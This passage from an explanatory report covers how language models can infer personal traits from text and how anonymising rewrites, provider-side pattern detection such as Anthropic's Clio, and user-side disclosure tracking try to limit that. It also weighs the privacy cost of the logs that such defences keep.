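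Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, try to preserve more meaning by first working out why the author is writing. If the nurse asks how to sleep after a night shift, deleting the night shift makes the question pointless, but the mention of the greyhound can be deleted. They report that their tool reduced correct inferences from 65.0% to 35.3% on PersonalReddit and from 60.7% to 41.0% on SynthPAI, and scored 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1 for preserving meaning. The older tool scored about 0.84 for meaning on both datasets but left fewer traits exposed on SynthPAI (33.4%).

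Some traits are much easier to hide than others. On PersonalReddit, Shen and colleagues reduced correct guesses about location from 59.3% to 9.8%, but correct guesses about income didn't fall. Guessing a location often depends on a few distinctive words. Income affects what people buy, worry about and take for granted, so clues to it appear throughout their writing. These tests also use only a few income categories, so lucky guesses are common.

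Yan and colleagues also tried adding a short string of text to the unaltered post that makes a model refuse to guess. This lowered accuracy to below 7% on several open models. However, finding a suitable string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and anyone who notices the string can delete it.

Rewriting has the same weakness as other defences if the tool checks only one post at a time. The nurse's four facts could appear in four separate posts, each of which fits at least 10,000 people. A tool with access to the whole blog could warn the nurse before the fourth fact went online, but it couldn't delete copies of the first three that readers had already saved.

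### Patterns across many accounts

AI companies can look for suspicious patterns across conversations as well as within them. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations and groups similar ones. Analysts normally see a description of each group instead of the conversations, but in safety investigations authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. Anthropic said Clio had helped it find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

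Grouping conversations by topic works well for spam because the conversations resemble each other. Someone piecing together facts about one person might ask about a purchase on Monday, a street on Wednesday and a photograph a week later. A system that groups by topic would probably put these in three different groups. To connect them, it would have to build a file on the person they concern.

Another limit is that a provider can't see what happens on models run elsewhere. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a tool that monitored social media for posts about protests in Western countries, apparently for Chinese security services. The tool seemed to run on Llama, a Meta model that people can download and use on their own computers. OpenAI could see some of the programming but not what the finished tool inferred about anyone.

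### What one provider's record leaves out

A provider can record only what it has disclosed itself. Suppose one company's chatbot reveals that the anonymous writer is a nurse who works nights, and another company's reveals that the writer has a greyhound and grew up in Wales. In the city of 2,000,000 adults, the first pair of facts fits about 4,000 people and the second about 500. Each company might reasonably consider its own disclosures safe, but together the four facts fit only about one person.

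The companies could share their records, but that would create a larger collection of facts about the writer than either had before. Sharing also wouldn't solve the problem of auxiliary knowledge. If a stranger and a colleague from the nurse's ward asked identical questions and received identical answers, no record of those exchanges could tell them apart, even though only the colleague would recognise the writer.

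People could instead keep their own record of what they disclose about themselves to every company they deal with. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for numbers like medical test results. A user's agent adds random noise to a blood sugar reading before sending it to an outside service. If the agent adds fresh noise each time, anyone who collects 16 copies can average them and cancel out about three quarters of the error. The system therefore adds noise once, saves the result and sends the same number to everyone, so further copies reveal nothing new.

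The method also calculates related figures, such as body mass index, from the noisy height and weight, because an index based on the true values could reveal more about them. In a simulated attack, increasing the number of requests from 1 to 16 reduced the error in the attacker's estimates from 21.8% to 6.2% when each request used fresh noise, but the error didn't change when the saved noisy values were reused. The method depends on the agent recognising every sensitive number, and it doesn't apply to clues in ordinary prose.

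Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes a running score for conversations with a chatbot. Software on the user's side gives each type of personal information a weight *w*, such as 0.6 for a name, 0.5 for a place, 0.3 for an employer and 0.6 for a salary. The score after each message is

score = Σ *w* × (1 + *α* × *d*)

where *d* is the number of other types the user has mentioned and *α* sets how much combinations count. If *α* is 0.1, a customer who gives a bank's chatbot their name, city, employer and salary in that order raises the score from 0.6 to 1.21, then 1.68, then 2.6. When the score reaches a threshold, such as 2, the software replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones before sending anything else. It changes them back in the chatbot's replies, so the user doesn't notice.

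This is easy to run, but the weights are Panjwani's own choices and the test used only four invented conversations. The score counts types of information and ignores how rare each detail is. It has no weight for a greyhound, although the dog narrows the search for the nurse more than any other fact. The company also receives the customer's real name before the software invents a new one, so anyone with the company's logs could compare the earlier and later versions of the conversation.

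A record kept on the user's side also protects only that user. It would not protect John, whose purchases and insurance claims are in other people's databases.

### The privacy cost of the record

A history-aware defence needs a log of past questions and answers, and such a collection makes inference easy. Without the log, someone who wanted to combine a company's answers about John would have to gather them first. The log stores them in one place. Anshumaan and colleagues point out that even an honest service may suffer a breach or receive a legal order to hand over its data.

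In May 2025 a US judge issued such an order, requiring OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. Publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The requirement lasted until September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing those details protects users less as models get better at inference.

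The record can also lead people to reveal more. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes how an assistant with a long-term memory carries forward what a user has said, along with its own guesses about the user, and often treats these as established facts in later conversations. According to the paper, this draws out further disclosures. A company could avoid this problem by keeping the filter's log separate from the assistant's memory.

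Deleting the memory altogether would make the assistant less useful. In Yang and colleagues' test, the assistant disclosed nothing when it had no history, but it declined all or part of the request in 53% of its answers, compared with 4% when it had the full history.

A company could reduce the risk by keeping only a running total, like a differential privacy budget, which reveals much less than a full log if someone steals it. But a total of two questions can't show that together they isolate Dodd's salary. The database has to store which groups the questioner asked about to detect that combination.

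Keeping records for a shorter time may work better. In exchanges of up to 20 turns between agents, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that 62% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, and found no evidence of steady accumulation after that. A defence that kept records for only one conversation might therefore catch most of them. But the experiment counted protected facts that agents disclosed directly, so it is weak evidence about harmless facts that become revealing only when someone combines them. A patient questioner could also wait until the company deleted the record, then continue.

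Keeping a record is easiest to justify when an organisation already holds the sensitive information and knows who is asking. A hospital's AI agents already have access to patients' files, so a record of staff members' questions adds relatively little risk, and the hospital can specify which conclusions it wants to protect. A public chatbot's operator doesn't already hold such information, and may not know who its users are or what they already know. Many of those users ask about their own health, work and relationships, so a record that could reveal the few who are investigating someone else would also contain private details about the rest.
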